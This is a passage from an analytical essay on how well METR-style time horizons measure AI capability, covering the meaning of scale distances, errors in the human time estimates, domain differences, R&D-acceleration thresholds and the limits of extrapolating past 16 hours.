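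A threshold in such a flat stretch would be a poor choice, because a model could cross it by chance. Nguyen and Fithian's new estimates for some models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes fall outside METR's published 95% intervals.

Nguyen and Fithian separate two properties that a horizon needs. It is *predictive* if human time helps predict which tasks a model will pass, and *comparable* if equal multiples of human time mean equal changes in difficulty. METR's suite is strongly predictive overall but only weakly so between 2 and 30 minutes, which also makes gains in that range hard to compare with gains elsewhere. To show this, they plot each model's chance of success at seven fixed task lengths, from 15 seconds to 16 hours, against its release date. The lines for 4 and 15 minutes run close together, so tasks of those two lengths are nearly equally hard for the models.

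### Can scores do more than rank models?

Distances on any scale of AI capability may not be meaningful. A test may show convincingly that one model is better than another, but how much better depends on the units. Hours and doublings, for example, rank the models identically but give different pictures of the gaps between them. The step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, from about 5 hours to 12, is larger than all the progress before it when measured in hours, but it is only a little over one doubling out of about fourteen since GPT-2 in 2019.

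We can't tell from human time which scale is right. If the time people need grows exponentially as tasks get harder for them, exponential growth in horizons might reflect steady growth in ability. Statistical models of ability have a similar weakness. They turn success rates into distances with a formula such as the logistic curve, and a different formula could fit the same results about as well but give different distances.

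In Nguyen and Fithian's item-response model, one unit of ability multiplies an AI model's odds of success by the same factor on every task. After rescaling, these abilities account for 99.6% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's horizons. For this suite, then, each doubling of the horizon multiplies the odds of success by roughly the same factor. No fit to METR's tasks can show whether the odds of passing them are the right measure of capability in general.

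Evaluators can also check a threshold without a full scale, because they only have to compare the model's success rate with a fixed mark, such as passing half of a defined set of eight-hour tasks. A claim that the pace of progress has doubled is meaningful only if a step on the scale represents the same gain in capability before and after the change.

### Whose hours, and at what work?

A threshold in hours changes if the human times are wrong. ErnestScribbler calculated how uncertainty in those times affects METR's horizons. If the times are all wrong in the same direction by about as much as one person's time differs from another's, the horizons change by a factor of 2.3. Accounting for failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%, because some people gave up on tasks that would have taken them longer. A 12-hour horizon would become 15 to 18 hours.

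Trends are much less sensitive. The doubling time for horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A factor of 2.3 is only 1.2 doublings, so the error would move the date of crossing a threshold by about five months at Moss's rate. ErnestScribbler notes that the doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, which the available data couldn't test.

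The kind of work matters far more. METR found that horizons for visual computer use, where the model has to work from what is on a screen, are 40 to 100 times shorter than for software tasks. It also estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. Even a sensible measure of task size can fail to predict success. On SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate, although higher-paid jobs should generally take longer.

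Naam found that, at 80% success, METR-style projections gave time horizons 33 times as long as those on OpenAI's internal work. At that ratio, a threshold of eight hours on METR's kind of task corresponds to about 15 minutes on the internal work. The horizons in *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast of rapid AI progress, are more than 100 times as long as the internal figures from OpenAI and Google. These ratios are rough, but a decision about automating a company's research should clearly use that company's mix of work.

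### Thresholds in recent assessments

The one-month mark in METR's original forecast is a 50% horizon on software and research tasks, with each task's weight divided by the square root of its family's size. Other forecasts use longer marks. Moss, for example, uses 125 years for the automated coder in a forecast by AI Futures, a group that models the arrival of advanced AI. METR notes that the forecast date for this coder can move between 2028 and 2050, depending on how sharply horizon growth accelerates.

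METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) instead measures how much AI speeds up the developer's own research. Mowshowitz (2026) summarizes the main result in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's own contribution to research probably accounts for most of the acceleration.

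This result doesn't depend on a chosen success rate or task length, but part of it still depends on the mix of tasks. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index has also been about twice as fast since October 2025. That index counts each benchmark once, however many tasks it has. The comparison also holds only if a point gained in 2026 represents as much progress as a point gained in 2024, so the doubts about distance apply to it in a way they don't to a plain success rate.

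METR also drew on other evidence, much of which had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how far the conclusion depends on any one mix of tasks. The interval is also wide for judging a threshold. If a policy required new safeguards once progress had doubled in speed, this estimate couldn't establish whether it had.

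METR's November 2026 update includes tasks where people judge the quality of the result, Newsroom America reports. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The first task's demanding pass mark makes a success meaningful but hides progress below it, because a model whose designs were nearly useful would score the same 0% as one whose designs were worthless.

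### Beyond 16 hours

METR added its warning about measurements above 16 hours on 8 May 2026, the day it published a result for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The longest tasks in the suite take 30 hours. A model with a 16-hour horizon and an average slope should pass 37% of tasks that long, so nearly all of its curve below 50% lies beyond the suite. A model with the same slope and a 60-hour horizon would pass 65% of them, and its 50% point would be entirely an extrapolation.

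For such a model, an evaluator can still give a lower limit on the horizon. If the model passed all 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and the tasks were independent, the exact 95% interval for its success rate on tasks like these would start at 89%. That would be good evidence that the model had crossed a 50% threshold at eight hours, but it would not show whether its horizon was 40 hours or 400.

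The reported horizons of about a working week come from tasks that Kinniment and colleagues added in November. The estimated human times for these tasks are far longer than those in the old suite, where METR found that a fifth of such estimates were off by more than a factor of four. If the new estimates are no better, a task labelled as 40 hours could easily take 10 or 160.

Nguyen and Fithian warn that longer tasks may also follow a different pattern. Difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time over most of the range up to 30 hours. Beyond that, it could flatten again, and models would cross that stretch quickly, or it could rise steeply, and horizons would seem to stall.

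The meaning of a long horizon is less clear too. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could work on them in parallel. In a long task, each step depends on earlier ones, as in debugging a complex system. But most projects that take people months also involve colleagues, and in January 2026 METR had no tasks in which a model exchanged messages with a person while working. A three-year horizon could therefore mean either that a model can replace someone who gets regular feedback from a manager, or that it can do the whole job alone.
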